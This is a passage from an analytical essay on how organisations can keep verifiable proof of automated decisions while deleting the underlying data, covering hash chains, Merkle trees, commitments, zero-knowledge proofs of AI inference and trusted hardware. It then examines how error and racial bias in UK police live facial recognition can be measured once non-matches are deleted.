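New York's experience supports a different objection, that records may go unread. The city agency reviewed the same 32 companies as the state Comptroller's auditors and missed most of the potential violations the auditors found. If nobody examines the logs, the people recorded in them bear the privacy risk without any benefit, and staff will soon notice that their actions have no consequences. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor their systems and report serious incidents, but the organisation reading the logs is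 then the one they would embarrass. Regulators can request the logs, but they first need to know of a possible problem.

Organisations may also record what is easy to record. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies asked to prove human oversight tend to produce an organisational chart. It argues that better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a rule for when to do so, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even a detailed log has this weakness, because software can easily record that a reviewer clicked "approve" at 10:42 but not whether she had read the application. A complete list of an AI agent's actions explains even less about why it took them.

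The AI Act mostly lets providers decide what to log, so a company with a weak product can comply by storing a lot of data that would never expose the weakness. An auditor checking whether a hiring filter discriminated might receive six months of server times and error codes, with no scores and no way to tell which applicants were women.

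## The case for keeping proof without keeping the content

An auditor may want to establish facts about a record without reading its content, such as whether it existed on a certain date, whether anyone has changed it since, or whether the operator handled it under the same rules as every other record. Cryptographic methods can establish such facts while keeping the content secret, and a few still work after the operator has deleted it. Arguments about deletion often overlook this possibility because they treat a record as something an organisation either has or lacks.

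In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues brought several of these methods into the legal debate. They doubted that publishing source code would make automated decisions accountable. If a tax authority publishes its rules for choosing whom to audit, cheats can avoid triggering them. If it publishes the data behind its choices, it exposes the taxpayers. And a taxpayer who has read the rules still can't tell whether the authority followed them in her case or an official singled her out. They proposed that authorities instead prove "procedural regularity", which means that an authority announced a set of rules and applied it consistently in each case.

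### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the same aim more generally. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset standards for who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. An old example is the secret ballot, which reveals the totals without revealing how anyone voted. Another is the bomb-sniffing dog, which is similar to the drug dogs in the American court cases.

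Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. The copy problem is that people who hand over data lose control of what the recipient does with it. The bundling problem is that a useful fact usually comes attached to others. A driving licence shown to prove age also shows an address, and video that places a suspect at a station shows everyone else who was there. The recursive oversight problem arises if an overseer looks at everything and reports only the relevant fact, because the overseer then knows more than anyone else and someone has to watch the overseer.

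They divide the solution into five parts. For a facial recognition system, these might be:

- input privacy: the software compares faces that its operator cannot see
- output privacy: nobody can work back from the published results to a person in the crowd
- input verification: the images really came from that camera on that day
- output verification: the software really made the comparison it was supposed to make
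- flow governance: no one can change these arrangements alone

The law firms and regulators in the previous sections mostly relied on rules for all five. The techniques below replace some of those rules with mathematics or hardware, but each covers only some of the five.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who keeps only a document's hash can therefore tell whether a document she receives years later is the original.

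A hash chain applies this to a log. The software calculates a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the one before, so the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

Suppose that a police van's log has three entries, and that an officer later edits the second to make it look as if the threshold had been 55 instead of 45. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

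| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Officer A loads watchlist 14 | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | 09:40 Officer B sets the threshold to 45 | c27e | 81d0 |
| 3 | 10:15 Alert, Officer C stops a man | 5b14 | e6a3 |

Nobody touched the third record, but its hash changes too because its calculation includes the second record's hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a final hash of e6a3, but the original log had 5b14.

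However, an officer who controls the whole log can replace the hashes as well as the record, and the new chain will be consistent. The auditor will notice only if someone outside the force already has a copy of the original hash, 5b14. The force therefore has to give its latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a regulator or a newspaper, and an insider can still change entries added since the last handover without being detected.

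### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain takes a lot of work. To confirm that the second record belongs to a log with a million entries, an auditor has to recalculate every hash after it. The formula above requires all the later records for this, so she sees a lot of other people's data.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one root hash is left. To prove that a record is in the tree, the operator gives the auditor that record and one neighbouring hash from each level. These hashes are strings that mean nothing to her, but she can combine them with the record's hash step by step and compare the result with the root she already holds. Each level halves the number of hashes, so proving one record takes three neighbouring hashes in a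 tree of eight records and about 20 in a tree of a million.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a hash tree for logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The tree also lets an operator prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Without such a proof, a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. To detect this, the regulator and the court still have to compare root hashes, or the operator has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones.

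Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if people audit it. An operator who knows that nobody will check a root hash can change the records it covers without being caught. New York's hiring law was also weak because it relied on checks that might never happen.

Crosby and Wallach's "safe deletion" feature is the closest their tree comes to reconciling deletion with record-keeping. Whoever adds an event flags it if the operator must keep it, and the software marks every branch that contains a flagged event. The operator can later remove any unmarked branch and keep only the hash at its top. An auditor can use the marks to check that the operator removed nothing it had to keep. In a test on four million events from 13 servers, Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting everything except one server's events. This removed about 98% of the events, and the rest remained verifiable.

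A police force could use this to delete its non-matches and prove that no alert had disappeared with them. But the proof would depend on the flags being correct. If the software had wrongly logged an alert as a non-match, the force could delete it and still pass the audit.

### Commitments and secret court orders

A plain hash does not always hide the record. A computer can hash every possible number plate within minutes, so anyone with a plate's hash can find the plate by trying them all. A cryptographic commitment prevents this guessing. In a simple version, the software adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and the operator keeps that number as the opening key.

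Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. The operator publishes the commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the record. Later it can give the record and the opening key to a judge, who checks that together they produce the published string. The operator can't substitute a different record. If a police force committed to its watchlist every morning, a man who suspected that officers had added his name only after stopping him could ask a judge to check whether it was on that morning's list.

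Commitments can also help show that a random choice wasn't rigged. An official who is supposed to pick people at random for an extra check could draw several lists and use the one he likes best. Kroll and colleagues suggest generating the list from a single starting number, which combines a value the authority has committed to in advance with others it doesn't control. An operator that kept a random sample of records for auditors could use the same method to show that it hadn't picked the records that made it look good.

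*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system of this kind for American courts. Judges can order technology companies to hand over data about a suspect, and they often seal the order, keeping it secret for a time so that the suspect doesn't find out. In 2016 American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, affecting 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget many sealed orders, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent.

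In the proposed system, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it and the date the seal expires on a public ledger that nobody can edit. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a proof that the request is consistent with a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The suspect can't learn anything from these postings. When the seal expires, anyone can see that an order is due to be opened and can check that the document the court releases is the one the judge signed.

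The design also produces national totals without collecting the judges' figures in one place. In the simplest case, a judge who issued seven orders splits that figure into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven, and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. Even 11 courts together could not work out the judge's figure. But if each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, the 12 sums add up to the national total. Frankle and colleagues found that their version could handle hundreds of judges, who don't all have to be online at once.

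Smith, whose complaint had prompted the work, called it a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would take it up (MIT CSAIL, 2018). The scheme keeps the orders, so the public gets proof straight away and the content later, and secrecy only delays scrutiny. An operator that deletes its data can still provide the proof, but it can't release the content later.

### Proving that a model produced a result

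A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but not that the operator processed it properly. The operator can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker publish commitments to the rules, the input and the outcome, and then prove that applying those rules to that input gives that outcome. A rejected job applicant could then check that the employer had used the same filter for her as for everyone else, without seeing the filter or other people's applications.

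Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for an AI model. The company first commits to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It then turns the whole calculation into equations between whole numbers. Most of a model's work is sums of products, and the sumcheck protocol can prove the value of a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. In each round the checker sends a random number and the company replies with a simple polynomial, which halves the number of terms still in question. If the total is false, the company has to send a false polynomial. That polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few points, so a random number will almost certainly expose it. For steps that are not sums, the company proves that every pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

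The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because it has to account for every intermediate number. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process) through a model with 13 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one newer graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

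An employer could easily afford 6.4 cents per job applicant, but a platform that screens hundreds of millions of posts a day would find it much harder to justify multiplying its computing costs by 40. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found in September that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs. It estimated that proofs for the most advanced models cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable. Two months later, that assessment already looks too pessimistic for open models of moderate size.

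Sable proves that a model gave a particular reply to a particular prompt, but it is not a zero-knowledge system. The checker has both the prompt and the reply, and the proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It has handled 111 tokens per second on one processor for a model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof checks only one token of the reply, and it does not check the random sampling that models normally use to generate text.

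Proofs also require exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI models use approximate arithmetic, and their results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests they process at once. Sable therefore proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token matches the original's 86% of the time. The company has to give its customers this version, because the proof would not cover answers from the original.

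A much faster method gives weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all of a model's intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only a sample of them for checking. For the same model, zkLLM took 388 seconds. A company that cheated in a small part of the calculation might escape one check, though probably not many. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, so this method keeps less of the content secret.

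A proof covers only the statement it proves. Kroll and colleagues point out that a lender could prove an applicant's credit score would have been the same if her gender had been different. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. A hiring filter that ignores gender but rejects people with career gaps may still reject more women than men, and a proof that it ignores gender would still be valid. An operator could also prove its rejection rates for men and women, but only if it had recorded each applicant's gender.

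### Trusted hardware and the warhead problem

Specialised chips can provide similar evidence with much less computation. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the software when the computer starts and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider compares this hash with that of a program whose code auditors have read. If the hashes match, she knows the computer is running that program. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a scheme in June 2025 in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines that pass such a check. They described it as an early sketch.

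Attestation makes deletion easier to audit. If auditors have read the code and seen that it erases every non-match, they can use attestation to check remotely that this code was running. But attestation covers only the attested computer, so it would not reveal a second cable from the camera to an ordinary recorder.

The outsider also has to trust the chip. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast but dependent on the manufacturer and on how well it built the protected part of the chip. According to noze, the chipmaker NVIDIA says its protections for one widely used AI processor do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters in an audit because the organisation being audited often owns the machine and can open it.

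Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the same problem when they need to confirm that an object a country has promised to dismantle is a real warhead. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but would also reveal secret details of the warhead's design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements, analyses them internally and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

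Neither side has much reason to trust the device. It may show a pass for any lump of metal if the host country built it, or secretly store the measurements if the inspectors did. They can't check by looking at the measurements, since the device exists to hide them. The two sides can examine the design together, build several copies, and choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. They can also test it on objects they know to be real or fake, but the inspectors would need a warhead they already know to be genuine.

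Trask and colleagues note that researchers in this field have begun to borrow from cryptography, and cite a zero-knowledge protocol for warheads that three scientists published in *Nature* in 2014. Its appeal is that inspectors would not have to rely on a sealed box to protect the secret.

A facial recognition system that reveals only its alerts raises the same doubts as the inspectors' box, but is much easier to test. An auditor can check whether it works by running a seeded test with volunteers. Checking whether it secretly stores the other faces is harder, because a system that stores them can raise exactly the same alerts as one that doesn't.

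### Destroying the key

An operator can encrypt each record with its own key, put only the record's hash in the log, and store the encrypted record elsewhere. To delete a record, the operator destroys its key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on forgotten backup tapes. The hash stays in the log, so the log's hash chain or tree remains intact and an auditor can still check that nobody has removed or reordered entries.

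*Vanish*, by Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, describes a related idea, self-destructing data. The researchers wanted to protect old emails and other archived copies held by companies from accidental exposure, theft and legal demands. If nobody can decrypt the provider's copy any longer, it doesn't matter that the provider forgot to delete it.

Destroying a record's key deletes its content only if nobody can calculate the key again. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging AI agents, stores hashes separately from encrypted content. Its software calculates each record's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can therefore receive three keys that open only those records. But anyone with the batch key can also recalculate a destroyed key, so an operator who wants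 to delete records needs an independent random key for each one, or has to destroy a whole batch at once.

If the record was a number plate or a simple yes or no, someone could recover it from the remaining hash by guessing, unless the software added a random number before hashing and the operator destroyed that number along with the key. The key can also be copied, like any other data. An outsider can't tell whether an employee wrote down the key before it was destroyed or saved the decrypted record.

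### False entries and envelopes that no longer open

All these methods protect a record from the moment it enters the system, but they can't make it true. If an officer falsely enters "passer-by consented to the search", the hash chain will preserve that entry. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that someone can insert garbage into their log. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that once an attacker controls the computer, new entries may be false, and they explicitly do not promise that every event reaches the log.

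Omissions are particularly hard to detect. In the court system that Frankle and colleagues designed, a company would notice if an agency sent it a request that did not match the public ledger, and could report this to the judge. But if the agency and the company colluded, they could post nothing. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology can't prevent this, and suggest that judges check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence. These checks would not catch surveillance that never led to a trial.

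It helps if the people in the records can check that they were included. An employer could give each applicant a receipt, which the applicant could later use to demand proof that their application was in the Merkle tree. If the employer left out a thousand rejected applications, any of those thousand people could discover it. A log of faces from a police camera lacks this safeguard, because people who walk past get no receipt and may not know the camera is there.

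Deletion also means that nobody can open the commitment later. The published string still proves that the operator committed to something on a certain date, but not what it was. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could punish an operator that fails to open a commitment, and presume that the missing file was unfavourable to it. American federal courts can already presume this about lost electronic information if a party destroyed it to keep it from the other side. But this reasoning fails if the operator deleted the record because privacy law required it to. For example, a court can hardly presume that a watchlist was unfavourable to a force that erased it within 24 hours, as its published policy promised.

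Someone else may still have the record after the employer deletes it. For example, the employer could send the applicant her score, the extracted text of her CV and the opening key before deleting its own copy. If she sued, she could open the commitment herself, and the employer couldn't deny that the record was genuine. She would be responsible for storing the record safely, but she could decide whether to keep it.

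A zero-knowledge proof also survives deletion of the data, as long as the operator produces it first. The force could prove, for example, that it had compared every face with the same watchlist at the same threshold, and then erase the faces. But it has to decide what to prove while it still has the data. The hospital in the previous section would have had to suspect its night-shift problem before it deleted the records.

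## Whether errors and bias can be measured after non-matches are deleted

A police force that deletes its non-matches can still count its false alerts, but not the wanted people the software missed. Facial recognition software can be biased by wrongly flagging more innocent people from some groups than others, or by missing more wanted people from some groups than others. Ordinary police records contain part of what an analyst needs to detect the first kind of bias, but almost nothing about the second.

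### What alerts can reveal

Statisticians call this problem verification bias, and it is familiar from medicine. Suppose a clinic gives everyone a quick test and sends only those who test positive for a definitive scan. The scans show how many positive results were wrong, but the patients whom the test wrongly cleared are never scanned, so nobody counts them as errors. If the clinic judged the test by the scanned patients alone, the test would appear to catch every case of the disease.

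The related term "selective labels" describes records in which a decision determines whose outcomes are known. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so its records cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

In the invented deployment from the first section, the system raised 23 alerts, 18 of them correct, and missed two wanted people. The force can calculate the system's precision, the share of alerts that were correct, as 78%. If the system had missed 18 wanted people instead of two, its true positive identification rate would have been 50% instead of 90%. The force could not detect this difference from its records, because it would have the same 23 alerts, the same 18 correct ones and the same estimate of the crowd.

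A drug dog's patrol record has the same gap. If the dog ignores a car with cocaine in the boot, the officers let the driver go and nobody records a mistake. The dog's handlers can only learn how often this happens by hiding drugs in test vehicles.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a typical record of this kind, lists about 18,285 faces, 12 alerts (all true) and seven arrests for a deployment in Ilford on 6 January 2026. It has columns for confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts, but none for ethnicity or for wanted people whom the cameras missed. The cameras could have missed any number of wanted people in Ilford, and the false alert rate would still be 0%.

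### Eight false alerts out of ten

False alerts are also hard to interpret if nobody knows who the non-matches were. Eight of the 10 people whom the Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure disturbing.

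Whether the imbalance is significant depends on how many of the passers-by were Black. If that share is p, and each false alert is equally likely to fall on anyone in the crowd, the chance that at least eight of the 10 fall on Black people is:

P(8 or more) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The result changes enormously with p:

| Share of passers-by who are Black | Chance of 8 or more out of 10 |
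|---|---|
| 13.5% | about 4 in a million |
| 30% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

The first row is close to the Black share of London's population. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Eight out of 10 would fall short of that standard only if the crowd were about 45% to 50% Black or more, depending on the exact test. Neither the Metropolitan Police's announcement nor the BBC's account gives the baseline that the force used for the false alerts, which may have been something other than the crowd, such as the people on its watchlists.

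South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the force attributes imbalances in its alerts to the crime hotspots where it sends the cameras. It also found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger Black population than the London average. The people scanned are not a cross-section of London, so the 13.5% baseline is probably too low. But more than half of the deployments were in other wards, so a crowd that was half Black over the whole year seems unlikely. The imbalance is probably larger than chance would explain, but people in a shopping street may not live nearby, so only a count of the crowd could confirm this.

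Even if the force was right about significance, its result would be weak evidence of fairness. Suppose half of the crowd is Black and the software falsely flags Black people at twice the rate of everyone else. On average, two thirds of the false alerts would then be for Black people. With only 10 false alerts, the imbalance would count as significant only if at least nine were for Black people, which would happen about 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the force could truthfully report no significant imbalance despite the difference in rates.

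A reasonably reliable test of that example would need about 50 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a later figure of 12 false alerts in a year, so collecting 50 could take more than four years. A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, so it takes longer to find out whether they are evenly spread.

A significant imbalance would still not prove the software was at fault, because the make-up of the watchlist also matters, as the National Physical Laboratory points out. Software tends to confuse people with others of the same sex and ethnicity. If a watchlist has twice as many Black faces as white ones, the software has about twice as many chances to mistake a Black passer-by for someone on it. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch argues that the watchlists are the problem, because ethnic minorities are over-represented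 on them.

An analyst needs to know the demographic make-up of both the watchlist and the crowd to tell a biased algorithm from a watchlist that over-represents some groups. Both make-ups can be measured without keeping face data. A police force could count the people on its watchlist by group before deleting it, using the ethnicity data in its custody records.

### One product, two tests

Essex Police commissioned two studies that tested Corsight's software on people whose identities were known. *Equality impact assessment*, by Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises the force's deployments, describes the first, which took place in February 2025. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge recruited 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment. At the force's usual threshold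 of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

The second was the National Physical Laboratory's test on stored video from London and Cardiff, in which the software identified 89% of the volunteers at the same threshold.

Chance can't explain a gap of 38 points, but the test conditions might. The National Physical Laboratory used reference photographs taken on the day of the walk, with the volunteers facing the camera in even light and without glasses. The volunteers had instructions not to look down at their phones as they approached, and all five days were bright and sunny. The laboratory chose to measure how well the software recognised the faces it processed, not how often people keep their faces out of view. It also ran the video offline, whereas a live system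 has to process video in real time. Essex Police (2026) warn in their operating procedure that an overloaded computer may skip frames and miss alerts.

Both tests may overstate the share of wanted people the system catches. Jennings notes that police photographs can be several years old, and wanted people, unlike actors, have a reason to avoid a marked van. Essex Police also publish the places and dates of most deployments in advance. The share for real suspects could be lower than 50.7%, and neither study could measure it.

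The setting made a difference even within the laboratory's test. The software identified 84% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on a day at Piccadilly Circus. This difference was statistically significant and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups. A single test in one street may therefore not show how well a force's system will work elsewhere.

### Who escapes notice

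In the Cambridge test, the system identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than white ones. Jennings puts the racial gap at about 10 people in every 100. Bland told the journalists Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black than if he is white.

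The laboratory's results are consistent with this. The software identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, the highest and lowest rates among the six groups of men and women the laboratory compared. The laboratory tested all six groups together and found that differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The gap between Black and white men is about three times its standard error, which would normally be strong evidence of a difference, but choosing the two most extreme groups after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. Part of the gap can also be explained without bias, because more Black volunteers took part on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best with everyone.

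The two studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Cambridge found a significant difference, and the laboratory found a smaller one in the same direction that its test could not distinguish from chance. A well-run test may easily miss a gap of this size. If a system identifies about half of the people on its watchlist, researchers need roughly 390 independent walks from each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. Ten walks by one person provide less information than one walk each by ten people, because a face that is hard for the software to match will probably be hard to match every time.

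Ordinary operations would never have revealed this difference. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white wanted people pass the cameras, and that the system flags 55 of the Black people and 45 of the white people, all correctly. Officers stop everyone it flags and treat them all alike. Reviewers who checked the alerts would find no errors in either group and the same proportion of arrests in both, but they would not find out that the system had missed 10 more white people than Black people.

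Essex Police nevertheless used a review of this kind as reassurance. After the Cambridge results, the force examined the outcomes of its earlier deployments and found no sign of disparity between groups following an alert, a stop or an arrest. It now reviews its alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. These reviews could show that officers treat people differently after an alert. The vendor says it has reduced the gap that the Cambridge researchers found, but the force would need to run another seeded test to check whether the gap is fixed, because its reviews cannot show this.

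### Too few false alerts to compare

Seeded tests are much better at measuring misses than false alerts. The laboratory expected about 1 false alert in 57,000 faces at Essex's threshold with a watchlist of 1,800, so volunteers could walk past the camera for weeks without triggering a false alert. To produce more, the laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 images, but it still recorded only seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, and they came from three people. The group averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software mistook for somebody else on about half of her 10 walks.

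The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups in these seven alerts, and classed the software as equitable at that threshold. It also wrote that the number was too low to reveal any variation. At lower thresholds, where there were more errors to count, the variation was plain. The following figures are the false positive identification rates with the large watchlist:

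| Threshold | Everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.93% | 10.24% | 0.24% |
| 45 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% |

The watchlist contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, so its make-up can't explain these differences. A disparity this large seems unlikely to vanish between thresholds of 50 and 55. It probably persists at 55, where errors are so rare that almost nobody suffers from them. The rarity of errors is a good reason to use the higher threshold, but it isn't evidence that the software treats everyone alike.

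Pete Fussey, an academic whom Essex Police have since asked to review their use of the technology, had criticised the Metropolitan Police on similar grounds. The Met's claims about bias relied on an earlier test of different software. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, Fussey called this a "weak statistical basis" because the analysis covered only seven false matches.

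The Cambridge test had even fewer, with six people misidentified according to Wilding and Booth. They report that four of the six were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge report describes this as unlikely to be due to chance alone, and if errors were unrelated to race, the chance of four or more out of six would be about 4%. Jennings nevertheless summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification. With six cases, one person more or less would change the conclusion, so neither reading deserves much confidence.

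Lowering the threshold could also reduce one kind of bias while worsening the other. The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering it, which would catch more of the suspects the system misses and might narrow the gap between groups. But the laboratory's figures suggest that a lower threshold would increase false alerts most among Black women. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected about 1 Black woman in 375 to set off a false alert, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests. With a list of 1,800, the rate would fall to about 1 in 3,700. Essex's recent lists have mostly held between 2,000 and 2,600 people, so the force may have more room to lower its threshold than a force with London's longer lists. To make this choice sensibly, it would need measurements of both misses and false alerts.

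### The pause in Essex

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition on 26 August 2025 and resumed in April 2026. The force has given two reasons for the pause. In one document it says it stopped after receiving the Cambridge study. Jennings also connects the pause with three false alerts between 18 and 26 August. These alerts show that live use can provide information about errors that a test does not.

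The first false alert involved a watchlist image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. The second scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The third involved a good-sized photograph of a missing child, taken from the side, and scored 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, but that test used only reference photographs of people facing the camera, so it could not measure how the software handles side views. Essex Police tell the public that poor-quality images caused all of the force's false alerts. That may be fair if a side view counts as poor quality, but the force's new minimum image size would not necessarily have excluded the child's photograph.

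Since the restart, the system has scanned 353,000 faces in 22 deployments and raised 173 alerts. These led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no reported false matches, according to a company announcement described in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare. If more than about 1 in 118,000 faces triggered a false alert, seeing none in 353,000 would be surprising. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because officers did not stop anyone after 30 of the alerts and may have judged those matches only by eye.

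The same figures allow a rough estimate of the misses, but only with help from the seeded tests. If the system correctly flagged A people and its true positive identification rate is r, then:

missed people = A × (1 − r) ÷ r

If all 173 alerts were correct, the Cambridge rate of 50.7% implies that about 168 wanted people walked past undetected, and the laboratory's rate of 89% implies about 21. The announcement is equally consistent with both figures. A commander deciding whether the vans are worth their cost would want to know whether they catch half or nine tenths of the wanted people who pass them, and running the vans for longer will not show which.

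The false alert rate also depends on the total number of faces scanned, and that total can be wrong. Jennings counts four false alerts in 76 deployments and 2,586,230 faces. The force's website gives the same number of false alerts and deployments, but "more than 108,000 faces". The first total implies a false alert rate of about 1 in 650,000, and the second implies 1 in 27,000. Nobody can now recount the faces, because the force has deleted them.

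### Finding the people the system missed

A force that wants to measure its misses can run seeded tests, keep a random sample of non-matches, or keep only the non-matches that came close to an alert. Recording totals for each group is cheaper and less intrusive, but it doesn't measure misses. The restarted deployments in Essex, which scanned 353,000 faces, are a useful case for comparing these methods.

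| Method | Passers-by whose data the force keeps | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded test | None, unless the force saves the video | Misses, including by group | Volunteers may be easier to recognise than suspects |
| Random sample of non-matches | About 10,500 to 82,500, to expect five misses | Misses | Too few misses to compare groups |
| Near-threshold cases | Perhaps 100 | A minimum number of misses | Omits people who scored low or whom the camera never captured |
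| Group totals | None | False alert rates by group | No information about misses |

Seeded tests take the most staff time. The laboratory's test used 401 volunteers at five deployments, and someone scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk. But the volunteers consented, and researchers could record their age, sex and ethnicity accurately by asking them. The rest of the crowd is scanned as on any other day.

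Saving the video for later tests is a bigger intrusion. The five recordings from 2022 show an estimated 132,000 members of the public who did not volunteer. The National Physical Laboratory holds no identifying data on them and discards any alerts they set off. The laboratory's test of Corsight's software depended on this footage, so the intrusion had a real benefit. A force could limit the intrusion by recording volunteers in a closed street, but the test would then lack the jostling and obstructed views of a real crowd.

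Checking a random sample of non-matches avoids the difference between actors and suspects, because it finds real people the system missed, but the sample has to be very large. If the system missed 168 people in Essex, about 1 non-match in 2,100 was a miss, and the force would have to keep about 10,500 randomly chosen non-matches to expect five misses. If it missed only 21, the force would have to keep about 82,500. Five misses would still give only a rough estimate, since a true average anywhere from about two to 12 could plausibly produce them. They would be far too few to compare men with women, let alone six demographic groups.

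Finding those five misses would also be difficult. Comparing 10,500 faces by hand with a watchlist of about 2,200 people would mean checking over 20 million pairs, so the force would have to use software. A second program may miss the same badly lit faces as the first. The force would also have to keep the watchlist until the check was finished. A random sample is therefore hard to justify for live facial recognition. It makes more sense where mistakes are common. An employer that rejects 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, would expect to find 10 mistakes in a sample of 100.

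Keeping only near-threshold cases means storing far fewer faces. At the laboratory's error rates, and with lists the size of Essex's, roughly 100 innocent people out of 353,000 would score between 40 and 55. A force could keep the faces in that range for a few days, have trained staff compare them with the watchlist, and then delete them. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 identified more than half of the volunteers who had been missed.

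Essex Police did something like this after a false alert in Southend on 19 October 2024. Staff ran the video of that deployment through the system again with the same watchlist and a lower threshold of 0.40. Jennings reports that the live system had raised five alerts, one of them false, and that the rerun also flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. If all four were genuine, the live system had detected at most half of the wanted people who passed, which fits the Cambridge result much better than the laboratory's. But the staff compared the pictures by eye and could not be certain. At the laboratory's error rates, a crowd of 39,401 would produce about eight false matches at that threshold, so some of the four may have been lookalikes.

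The exercise was possible because the force still had the video and had either kept or rebuilt the watchlist. Essex Police now delete watchlists within 24 hours, but their procedure allows them to keep data longer for an evaluation if they document it and delete the data when the evaluation ends. A force could therefore plan such a check in advance and still delete data as a general rule.

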